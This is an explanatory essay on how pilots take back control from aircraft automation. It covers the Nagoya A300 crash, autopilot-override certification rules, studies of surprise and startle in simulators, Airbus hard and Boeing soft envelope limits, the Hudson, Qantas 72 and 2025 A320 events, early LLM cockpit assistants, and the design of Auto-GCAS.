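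The first officer had disconnected both autopilots two and a half minutes earlier and was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, a control on the thrust levers that commands a go-around. Thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain pointed out the mistake and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode and correct back down to the path. The first officer pushed the nose down. The captain warned twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but neither pilot cancelled it.

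Both autopilots came on thirteen seconds after the go lever was triggered. The voice recorder captured no clear statement from either pilot about using them. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots commanded a climb.

The first officer's push held the elevators nose-down. Over about 18 seconds, the autopilots moved the horizontal stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The elevators and stabiliser largely offset each other for a while, so the aircraft continued its approach and the crew did not realise how far out of trim it was.

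The autopilots stayed on for about 30 seconds. *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, an online synopsis of the accident, puts the disconnection some 40 seconds after the captain noticed the mode. Disconnecting the autopilots did not move the stabiliser back, and it remained near its nose-up limit for roughly another 23 seconds.

The captain took over at about 510 feet, 57 seconds after the go lever was triggered, and the elevators went almost to their nose-down limit. The increasing angle of attack triggered alpha floor, an automatic function that raises thrust to protect against a stall. On an aircraft with engines below the wing, extra thrust also pushes the nose up. Thrust fell briefly, then rose again after the captain abandoned the landing, with the stabiliser still set for a steep climb. The aircraft pitched up, lost speed, stalled after reaching about 1,730 feet and hit the ground 100 seconds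 after the go lever was triggered. Seven passengers survived.

The crew knew the mode within seconds but did not understand its consequences, and the investigators found no warning that would have alerted them directly to the stabiliser. Their pushing then made the problem worse. Early on, pressing the disconnect button would probably have been enough. By the time the captain took over, the crew also had to undo the trim and manage the pitching effect of the engines, close to the ground.

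The commission listed twelve contributing factors, only some of them pilot errors. They included the design of the go lever, unclear descriptions in Airbus's manual, poor crew coordination and the captain's late takeover. An operating manual used in Japan did warn that pushing against the autopilot would not cancel its trim orders, but the warning helps only pilots who can remember it while struggling with the controls.

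### What changed after the accident

Before the crash, Airbus had issued a service bulletin (a manufacturer's notice of a modification) for a change to the flight control computers. The change would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot applied enough force to the control wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. The autopilots engaged at about 1,040 feet, so the modification would probably have disconnected them when the first officer pushed the control wheel.

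A week after the accident, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the airline to make the change, and the airline finished by 7 September 1994. In August the French authority ordered the change for the aircraft type, with a deadline of 24 months. The FAA gave operators 60 days from 2 November, and Airbus reclassified the bulletin as mandatory in December.

In a letter of 31 August 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the autopilot disconnect under a specified pilot input at any altitude and in any mode, and that crews receive a noticeable alert whenever the stabiliser moved. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission asked for functions to stop the stabiliser from moving against the elevators during a long override, and for a review of how alpha floor behaves when an aircraft is badly out of trim. It also recommended better training, but accepted that "there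 is a limit to how thoroughly a crew can be taught" to handle such emergencies.

### The rule on disconnecting and pushing back

The general American rule on autopilots, section 25.1329 of the airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes, barely addressed this kind of struggle. Its older version, which the Code of Federal Regulations preserves as *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots could disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively" to stop it interfering with their control. It is not clear that the autopilots at Nagoya would have failed this requirement.

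In 1997 the FAA asked an advisory committee to update the rule and align it with its European equivalent. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) rewrote the rule, and the new version applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones. FlightGlobal reported that the reasons for the rewrite included four business-jet incidents that the FAA thought "could just as easily have been accidents". The European rule, CS 25.1329, has the same basic requirements.

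The current US regulation, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, requires a quick disconnect control for the autopilot on both control wheels, or their equivalent, and one for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning distinct from all other cockpit warnings. Without these warnings, both pilots could believe the autopilot was still flying. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command.

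In normal conditions, disengaging the automation must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the aircraft. In rare or abnormal conditions the disturbance may be larger, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. These limits address handovers like the one on the Boeing 747 near San Francisco. Under a principle called "bark before bite", the FAA's guidance adds an alert before such a handover, for instance when the aircraft has been out of trim for some time.

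Under a separate paragraph of the regulation, an engaged autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. The FAA describes two ways to comply. The autopilot can disconnect when the force is large enough to show that the pilot intends to override it, or it can stay engaged if neither a long push nor a sudden release creates a danger. Even when the force is too small to disconnect the autopilot, the automatic trim should not oppose the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable aircraft motion once the autopilot disconnects. At Nagoya, the trim opposed the pilot much as described here.

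Under the rule, therefore, a hard push may not switch the autopilot off. A pilot who changes aircraft type may find that the same push has a different result, which is a reason to take seriously the Japanese commission's proposal to standardise these functions across manufacturers. The American rule for large helicopters, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), begins by requiring that one pilot can overpower the system. Overpowering the autopilot is useful in the first seconds, but it did not stop the stabiliser from moving at Nagoya, where the first officer kept it up for half a minute.

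Section 25.1329 covers autopilots, flight directors (which display steering cues) and automatic thrust. It does not require a button for disconnecting the flight control computers beneath these systems. It also assumes that, after a malfunction, the pilot will begin to correct the flight path "within a reasonable period of time". How certification uses that assumption is a matter for the safety assessment, but experiments can measure how long pilots take.

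### Surprise in the simulator

In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams published a NASA simulator study of how 18 experienced Boeing 747 pilots handled abnormal events. Pilots took longer to respond when an event was unexpected, and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. Aviation Week, in *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable*, reported the implication that regular training was not giving pilots expertise in realistic problems they did not expect. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) wrote in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that the study did not report checking whether the events had surprised the pilots, and they included such a check in their own experiment.

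Twenty airline pilots, with an average of almost 7,000 flying hours, flew the same stall twice in a moving simulator. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without alerting them. The pilots knew a stall was coming in one run, but in the other they believed the stall exercises were over and a session on spatial disorientation had begun. Just as the stall started, the experimenters drew the pilots' eyes from the instruments by asking them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the thrust levers. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and the other half had it second.

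The pilots took an average of 2.02 seconds to make their first significant control input when they expected the stall and 4.12 seconds when they did not. Landman and colleagues also checked four parts of the recovery procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met it, stall expected | Pilots who met it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
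| Start by pitching down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pitch down enough, without pulling up too early | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the criteria in the surprise stall than in the expected one, and five met three fewer. The pilots who missed criteria had departed from the procedure, but every pilot recovered the aircraft without a dramatic loss of height. The average loss was 1,693 feet in the surprise run and 1,508 feet in the expected one. Many pilots also missed criteria in the expected stall, so the short practice session had not made them fully proficient. Better training might have reduced the effect of surprise.

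The extra 2.1 seconds would reduce the margin in the TCAS example from 4 seconds to 1.9. This delay does not measure surprise alone, because the pilots were also looking away. For an override, the more troubling result is that only six of 20 surprised pilots began with the right action, since a quick input in the wrong direction or on the wrong control does not complete the chain.

The trim results are directly relevant to the Nagoya accident. The simulator had moved the pitch trim by 48 per cent of its maximum nose-up input, and every pilot said afterwards that they had not noticed. The trim wheels were silent, which removed a cue. But when surprised, 17 of the 20 pilots did not use nose-down trim to recover, although the briefing had included it.

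### Newer experiments on startle and urgency

Surprise and startle are different reactions. Surprise comes from a mismatch between events and expectations, and it forces a pilot to rethink what is happening. Startle is a rapid physical and emotional response to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They put 26 professional pilots through eight short flights in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, with events that included an engine failure, a flap that stuck on one side, shifting cargo and a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots heard a stream of numbers and had to click the autopilot disconnect button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The more startled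 they reported being, the more slowly they processed the numbers. Reported surprise had no significant relationship with their performance.

This finding is compatible with the earlier result, because Chen and colleagues measured spare mental capacity on a secondary task, while Landman and colleagues measured the recovery itself. A surprised pilot might answer the numbers at the usual speed and still choose the wrong remedy. The finding suggests caution about very loud or abrupt alarms in systems that hand back control. Such alarms shorten the first step, noticing, but may slow diagnosis.

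Urgency also seems to affect how accurately pilots fly. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared a partial instrument failure with an event that needed immediate action. In the first experiment, 27 trainees flew a single-engine simulator, and the urgent event was a stall. Their average error, on an index combining heading, altitude and speed, was 0.073 with the stall and 0.064 with the instrument failure. In the second, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, and the urgent event, an engine failure, had a much larger effect. It also raised their heart rate and anxiety.

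Part of this is mechanical, since a stall or a failed engine pushes the aircraft off its target however well the pilot responds. The participants were trainees with about 240 flight hours each, far fewer than an airline captain has. The study supports the claim that unfamiliar equipment and urgent faults are a bad combination, but it is a weaker guide to how often airline crews would fail. Earlier results disagree even on the basic effect. Peng and colleagues cite one experiment in which unexpected engine failures led to worse landings and another that found no significant difference.

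These experiments all tested stalls, failed equipment or false warnings. None tested an autopilot pursuing the wrong goal while appearing to work normally, as at Nagoya and Toulouse. The early steps could take much longer in that situation, because no bang, alarm or sudden drop would alert the pilot.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Researchers have begun to test assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in simulated cockpits. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator, live flight data, weather reports and aircraft manuals. After a system failure, for example, it can recommend a suitable airport for a diversion. Professional pilots took part in a first evaluation of whether it could give relevant advice while leaving authority with the pilot. Since it only advises, the pilots had no control to take back. If a recommendation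 were wrong, though, the pilot would still have to notice the error and work out why it was wrong, which are the first steps in taking back control.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) adapts its guidance to the pilot's mental state and performance. Pilots used it for a preflight task in a virtual-reality cockpit, and the researchers compared it with random guidance and a baseline. Preflight checks take place on the ground, where a pilot can stop and think. The experiment can show whether adaptive guidance helps with a checklist, but not how quickly pilots react when an assistant lowers the landing gear or changes the route at the wrong moment.

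These two experiments therefore don't show how reliably a pilot would catch and reverse a bad decision by an AI that can act, which is the most important question for partial authority. In a useful test, the assistant would perform well for hours, then make a plausible mistake without an alert. The test would time each step until the aircraft was safe, and would also have to count the pilots who never noticed the mistake.

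### What simulators cannot show

Pilots who volunteer for a simulator experiment expect something to go wrong, probably within an hour or two, while an airline pilot may go for years without seeing the same failure. Landman and colleagues had to invent a second half of their experiment to get around this, and Chen and colleagues added extra blocks of numbers so that pilots would not learn to associate the task with trouble. These methods hide when an event will happen and what it will be, but they cannot recreate the state of mind of a pilot on an ordinary flight, where most likely nothing will go wrong.

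A simulator also cannot put the pilot's life at risk. Pilots in the Landman experiment did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise run, and the researchers did not rule out that the stress of a real emergency would impair pilots more. Real delays are therefore probably longer than the simulator averages for pilots who were not distracted. However, pilots who already expect trouble can respond faster. The Qantas captain, who was already flying by hand and had been dealing with faults for two minutes, responded about a second after the nose dropped, faster than either average in the Landman experiment.

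Training can narrow the gap between how well pilots handle expected and unexpected events, at least in simulators. Landman (2018) found that pilots coped better with an unexpected situation after training with unpredictable and varied scenarios. Landman (2023) compared two ways of teaching stall recovery to 40 airline pilots. In a later surprise test, pilots who had trained by letting a stall develop before recovering pitched down less aggressively than those trained to recover at once, but felt more time pressure.

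Both studies judged the result in another simulator session. *Recovery from startle and surprise* notes the same limitation in research on techniques pilots can use to steady themselves after a shock, and surveys pilots instead. A survey can cover real events, but it relies on memory and leaves out crews who did not survive.

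## How flight envelope protection limits the pilot's commands

Modern fly-by-wire airliners have limits that stay in place when the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes, angles of attack and loads within which it stays controllable and structurally sound. Airbus extended protection to all the critical limits of this envelope, largely with the A320 in 1988. The flight control computers reduce any pilot command that would take the aircraft past a limit.

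The pilot cannot exceed a *hard limit* in normal operation, however hard they pull. A *soft limit* resists the pilot but yields to more force. Airbus uses hard limits and Boeing prefers soft ones. Designers who choose a hard limit make the final decision at the edge of the envelope themselves, years before the flight, instead of leaving it to the pilot.

### From stick movement to elevator

The sidestick of an Airbus in normal flight sets a target for the aircraft's response, not a position for the elevators, and the computers move the elevators as far as necessary to reach it. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, give the quantity behind this target, called C* ("C star"), as:

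C* = (V ÷ g) × pitch rate + load factor

V is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the pitch rate is how fast the nose is rising or falling. The load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in level flight, and at 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy as usual.

When the pilot pulls back on the stick, the computers convert its position into a target, check the target against the limits and move the elevators. Sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the computers adjust the elevators until it matches the target. If the pilot demands more than 2.5 g, the computers use 2.5 g as the target, so pulling harder has no further effect.

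Engineers call the equations that do this a control law. *Normal law* applies when everything works, and Lombaerts and colleagues list the main limits it imposes.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law | How the computers apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g, with flaps, slats and landing gear retracted | Cap the pilot's demand |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 30° nose-up | Cap the pilot's demand |
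| Bank | 67° | Beyond 33°, make the stick command a bank angle instead of a rate of roll |
| Angle of attack | A maximum that depends on the flap and slat setting | Above a threshold, make the stick command an angle of attack |
| Speed | Close to the maximum operating speed or Mach number | Raise the nose, which the pilot cannot override by hand |

The 67-degree bank limit is close to the steepest bank that the 2.5 g load limit allows in a level turn. In such a turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which gives 2 g at 60 degrees and about 2.56 g at 67 degrees. A pilot who banks to the limit would therefore need slightly more than 2.5 g to hold altitude.

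Angle-of-attack protection changes what the stick does. Above a threshold angle, each stick position commands a specific angle of attack, and full back stick commands the maximum permitted. If the system works as intended, the pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the wing. In overspeed protection, the computers go beyond limiting commands and start a nose-up manoeuvre that the pilot did not order.

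Pilots may get little indication that they have reached a limit. None of the Airbus protections that Lombaerts and colleagues list changes the force on the sidestick, and the load factor limit has no display or sound either.

The limits are also fixed in advance, so they do not adjust to damage or ice. Ice on the wing lowers the angle of attack at which the wing stalls, possibly below the maximum the computers allow. Lombaerts and colleagues designed a version that estimates the real envelope during flight and moves the limits to match. Airline crews tried it on difficult approaches and landings in a simulator at Delft, and the researchers concluded that it helped the crews significantly. This version could also make the controls heavier near a limit, which would give an Airbus-style system some of the feel of a soft limit.

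### When the protections fall away

According to Airbus, the normal-law protections keep working after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The aircraft then changes to *alternate law*, in which, according to Lombaerts and colleagues, it loses its angle-of-attack and bank protections but keeps the load factor limit. Further failures can put the aircraft in *direct law*, in which the stick moves the control surfaces much as it would in a conventional aircraft.

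The pilot therefore gains freedom as the aircraft's condition gets worse. In its description of the Safety Beyond Standard programme, Airbus says the pilot must then keep the aircraft's limits in mind and avoid excessive speed or stress. This is hard for a pilot who is also dealing with several failures. Full back stick, which is safe in normal law, can stall the aircraft once the angle-of-attack protection is lost. Since 2020, the programme has made more alerts and protections available in alternate law.

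Some protections also switch off when nothing has failed. One example is a tailstrike on a JetBlue flight, described in a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2026). The aircraft bounced on landing, and the first officer began a go-around with the stick fully back. A function that limits the pitch rate after touchdown had switched off, as designed, when the crew selected go-around thrust. The nose rose too far and the tail hit the runway. The NTSB attributed the accident to the first officer's excessive input and the falling airspeed.

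### Soft limits on the Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 is also fly-by-wire, but its crew can exceed the limits. According to *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), warnings sound and appear on the displays as the pilot approaches a limit, and the controls become heavier. A pilot who decides that the situation justifies it can keep pulling. The crew can also use a single guarded switch to get direct control of the aircraft.

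Evans found no equivalent switch on Airbus aircraft. Other manufacturers let pilots bypass particular functions. On Embraer and Canadair regional jets, for example, a pilot could disconnect the stick pusher, which lowers the nose to prevent a stall.

The extra force makes the pilot less likely to exceed the limit by accident and lets the pilot feel that the aircraft is close to it. The pilot still has to interpret that resistance correctly, perhaps when the aircraft is a second or two from hitting the ground.

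### The argument over 2.5 g

Airbus limits the load to 2.5 g because the structure has to carry that load in service. Designers add a safety factor of 50 per cent, so the structure should withstand about 3.75 g without breaking, although it may be permanently damaged. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted pilots to be able to use this reserve in an emergency. He accepted that a load above the reserve might damage the aircraft, but pointed out that its integrity is "more severely compromised by terrain impact". According to Evans, the proposal was a button on the sidestick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second.

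Suppose that a crew in level flight sees rising ground two seconds ahead and pulls up, and that the aircraft reaches the chosen load factor at once. The height gained is roughly half of (load factor − 1) × g × time squared. The wing can produce that load factor only above the level-flight stall speed multiplied by the square root of the load factor.

| Load factor | Lowest speed at which the wing can produce it | Height gained in two seconds |
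|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 1.58 × stall speed | 97 feet |
| 3 g | 1.73 × stall speed | 129 feet |
| 3.5 g | 1.87 × stall speed | 161 feet |

At high speed, the second press of Rogers' button would gain the aircraft 64 feet more height than the Airbus limit allows, which could be enough to clear a ridge. The case for soft limits is strongest here, because the crew has seen the terrain late, the wing can still produce more lift, and damaging the aircraft is much better than crashing.

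The same figures show that removing the load limit gains no height below about 1.6 times the stall speed, because the wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 g. Airliners fly their final approach below this speed. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, objected to Rogers' button on related grounds, saying that another half a g could turn an approaching stall into a real one.

Hesitation can also cancel the benefit of pulling harder. A pilot who waits half a second and then pulls 3.5 g climbs only about 90 feet in the two seconds, less than a pilot who pulls 2.5 g immediately. Airbus's case for hard limits depends on this immediate response. Lauber explained that with full back stick the aircraft pitches to the best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. The pilot doesn't have to judge how hard to pull and, according to Airbus, loses less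 height than if they judged the escape manually. Airline pilots may rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers, so few of them would be able to reliably tell 3 g from 4 g by feel.

Supporters of soft limits often cite the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g during the recovery, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they still landed. The example is mixed, since the load was far above 3.75 g and the crew survived partly because the aircraft was stronger than it had to be. Lauber argued that an Airbus A340 would never have reached the dive, because its low-speed protection would have stopped the autopilot from holding altitude while the speed fell. That seems plausible for this accident, but Lauber also conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

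On its own, the 2.5 g argument supports hard limits for most crews, because the extra margin helps only at high speed and only if the pilot uses it immediately. Estimating how often pilots would need the margin and how often they would misuse it requires a probability model. The calculation also assumes that the computers know the aircraft's true state and carry out the pilot's command in full up to the limit, but either assumption can be wrong.

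### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), all 150 passengers and five crew got out, but one flight attendant and four passengers were seriously injured.

In the last 150 feet, the aircraft was slow enough to activate the angle-of-attack protection. To raise the nose and soften the impact, the captain pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and had it against its stop in the last 50. The nose rose less than would be expected from this input. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a summary of the accident, states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

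*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the investigation's explanation of why the aircraft responded less to the captain's increasingly large inputs near the water. While the protection is active, the software includes a term that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed and back, and this term weakened the response. The aircraft touched down at 125 knots while descending at 750 feet per minute. Its angle of attack had risen from about 8 degrees to about 13, still below the maximum.

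Full back stick therefore did not give the captain all of the wing's remaining performance. Damping a slow oscillation makes sense at altitude but has little value in the last few seconds of a flight. This qualifies Lauber's argument, which assumed that a pilot who pulls fully back gets the best performance the aircraft can deliver.

The captain would not necessarily have done better without the protection. The aircraft was slow and close to the water, with almost no thrust, so the same pull might have stalled an unprotected aircraft. A skilled pilot with a soft limit might have touched down more gently, but with little room for error.

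The NTSB found that pilots would better understand the aircraft's pitch response if they learned that flight envelope protection can weaken their inputs, and it recommended requiring Airbus operators to teach this in ground school. This training might help a pilot plan the approach speed, but it could not have made the aircraft respond more strongly to the captain's inputs at 50 feet on flight 1549.

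### Qantas 72

On the Hudson, the computers had accurate data and weakened a command, whereas on the Qantas A330 they responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data with a manoeuvre that nobody had ordered. A very high angle of attack normally means that a stall is close, and the remedy is to lower the nose, so the response would have been sensible if the aircraft had really been near a stall.

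The software was generally very good at rejecting bad readings, according to the ATSB, but it could not handle several spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart. This limitation had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Twelve people were seriously injured in that pitch-down, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

The lowest recorded load was −0.80 g, according to the summary in *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*. That is within the −1 g limit of normal law. The manoeuvre caused all those injuries without exceeding this limit, which protects the aircraft's structure but gives little protection to passengers not wearing seat belts.

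The accident also complicates Airbus's assurance that protections survive any single failure. Only one of the three air data units had failed, and the protections did remain available, but this left the crew less safe than if the computers had stopped responding to angle of attack altogether.

A soft limit would have let the captain overpower the nose-down command, which is a much stronger argument for soft limits than the extra height at 3.5 g. It could have shortened the dive but probably not prevented the first injuries, because the elevators reached their furthest position just as the captain began to pull.

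False activation was also a concern on the smaller Airbus models. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016), the FAA proposed new computers or software for the A320 family to prevent it, warning of "a continuous nose down pitch rate" that could make the aircraft harder to control.

### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The A320 lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB (NTSB Reports, 2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

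Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), indicate that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot, which stayed on throughout, corrected it. Airline pilots in the surprise stall experiment took about four seconds to make their first significant input, so a crew caught off guard could have done little before the pitch-down ended.

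The BEA thought the pitch-down probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) explains that an A320 has two ELACs, which control the elevators and ailerons and apply the envelope protections. The first normally does this, and the second is its backup.

Four weeks later, Airbus told operators to change the software on a large part of the fleet before the next flight. The alert, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), limited the problem to one type of ELAC running software version L104 and required a return to the previous version, L103+. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the structure. The 2.5 g limit would not protect against this if the computer that applies it caused the movement.

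EASA and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the change might affect about 6,000 jets. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work. Labour came to three hours, or $255, per aircraft.

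According to Airbus's alert, L104 supports the first step of Safety Beyond Standard, the programme that keeps more protections in alternate law. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* also connected the grounding to an update meant to prevent loss of control. An improvement to one safety function thus appears to have created a new way for the aircraft to move by itself. Airbus has shown that the software version contained the weakness, but not that the new protections did.

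The physical cause is less certain. Airbus (2025) said that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Ryden and Dyer, radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, found this puzzling. In *Expert comment* (2025), they wrote that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October, the day of the flight. A large increase occurred on 11 November, almost two weeks later.

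Radiation could still be the cause. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor, and suspects that this happens quite often at cruising altitude. Avionics normally tolerate such errors by comparing several channels that do the same calculation, or by keeping several copies of important data. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, with too little protection in the software. If ordinary radiation was enough to cause the fault, the weakness was more dangerous than Airbus's reference to solar flares implied, because aircraft would have been at risk on every flight.

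EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July. It kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but allowed other suitable computers as well as those with L103+. EASA now attributes the susceptibility to a software update, but the NTSB names the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB lists the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause.

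This event is weak evidence in the dispute between hard and soft limits. The pilots were not trying to exceed a limit, and the autopilot ended the pitch-down without their help. A soft limit like the 777's would not have stopped a computer fault from moving the elevators. In both Airbus upsets, software with enough actuator authority to prevent a stall also had enough to injure people when it malfunctioned.

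### Accident rates

Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Such a reduction would far outweigh a few upsets. The protections very likely contributed to it, because they act directly against stalls, overspeed and extreme attitudes.

But Airbus does not explain how it calculated the figure, including which older aircraft it used for comparison and whether it counted accidents per flight. Newer generations also have better displays, autopilots, engines and warning systems, and the aircraft are younger. Pilot training, maintenance and weather information have improved during the same decades, and airlines with more money for all of these tend to buy newer aircraft. The 89 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

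The figure also doesn't show whether hard or soft limits are better. Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787 among its examples of aircraft with envelope protection, so the "latest generations" probably include both aircraft with hard limits and aircraft with soft limits. Even separate figures for Airbus and Boeing would need adjustment, because their aircraft also differ in controls, displays and automatic thrust.

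## How automatic functions take control from the pilot

Envelope protection limits a pilot's commands but normally leaves the pilot flying. Other automatic functions fly the aircraft themselves, for a few seconds or until it has stopped on a runway. Such a takeover has four stages. The *trigger* is the condition that starts it. The pilot then usually gets a *last chance* to respond before the function begins its *manoeuvre*. The final stage is *hand-back*, when control returns to the pilot.

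The pilot's authority can change from one stage of an automatic takeover to the next. Before the takeover, an ordinary movement of the stick may be enough to prevent it, but once the manoeuvre has begun, the pilot may need a particular switch to stop it. Someone must be able to fly when the system hands back control, so it matters whether the designers assumed the pilot would be briefly distracted or unconscious.

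### How Auto-GCAS chooses its moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious from a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA developed Auto-GCAS to prevent them.

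*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flight tests on a modified F-16 in 1998, explains how the test version worked. The computer took the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and checked it with a radar altimeter. It searched a digital terrain map for ground that could be a hazard and reduced this to a two-dimensional profile. It then simulated a recovery from the aircraft's current speed and attitude, allowing for fuel already burned, the weight and drag of any weapons, and its own processing delays. The recovery began when

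lowest clearance on the predicted recovery path ≤ minimum height set by the pilot

The computer therefore predicted the recovery as well as the crash. A pilot could dive steeply at the ground without the computer intervening, as long as a recovery would still clear the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an implicit method, because nobody has to map every safe combination of height, speed and attitude in advance. However, the predictions become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

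A rough formula shows how much height a recovery needs once the wings are level:

height lost ≈ speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ (g × (load factor − 1))

An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 470 feet before a steady 5 g pull brings it level. The load takes about a second to build up, which adds roughly 170 feet to the loss. In a demonstration dive toward a mountainside at about this speed and angle, the pull-up began 750 feet above the minimum height. The rising ground and processing delays could explain the remaining 110 feet.

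About five seconds before the takeover, two arrowheads appeared on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, signalling a last chance to act. The arrowheads moved together as the takeover approached. When they met, a cross flashed and a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!" If the aircraft was inverted, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky. It then rolled the aircraft upright at 180 degrees per second and pulled up at 5 g or, at low speed, as hard as the wing allowed. Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, the system disengaged and announced "You got it!"

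The version now in service follows much the same sequence. In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student could not respond to the calls or the cockpit warnings while unconscious. Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

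### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers gave Auto-GCAS three requirements and ranked them. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* sets them out in order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation.
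3. *Prevent collisions.* It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to avoid hitting the ground.

Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's requirements. Under the first requirement, doing nothing is preferable to a recovery that could itself endanger the aircraft, even if that leaves a collision unprevented. On the 1998 test aircraft, Auto-GCAS switched to standby whenever the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected alternate flaps. An automatic 5 g pull-up could be dangerous in these situations, so the pilot had no protection from the system.

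Acting late helps meet the second requirement. Engineers call an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive intervention a *nuisance*. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives two conditions for avoiding one. The recovery must use the greatest permitted command, such as the maximum load factor, and its lowest point must just touch the edge of the protected zone above the ground. A gentler pull would have to begin earlier, when the pilot might still be about to act.

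Waiting also lets the computer tell an unintended dive from a deliberate one. An attacking pilot and an unconscious pilot may follow the same path for several seconds, but the attacking pilot then pulls up. Hobbs and Li (2023) explain in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that Auto-GCAS manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have. The 1998 flights suggest that this delay can be short. In one run at a mountain, the system took over at about the moment the journalist in the back seat wanted to tell the pilot to pull up. The test pilot called it "pretty close to my comfort level".

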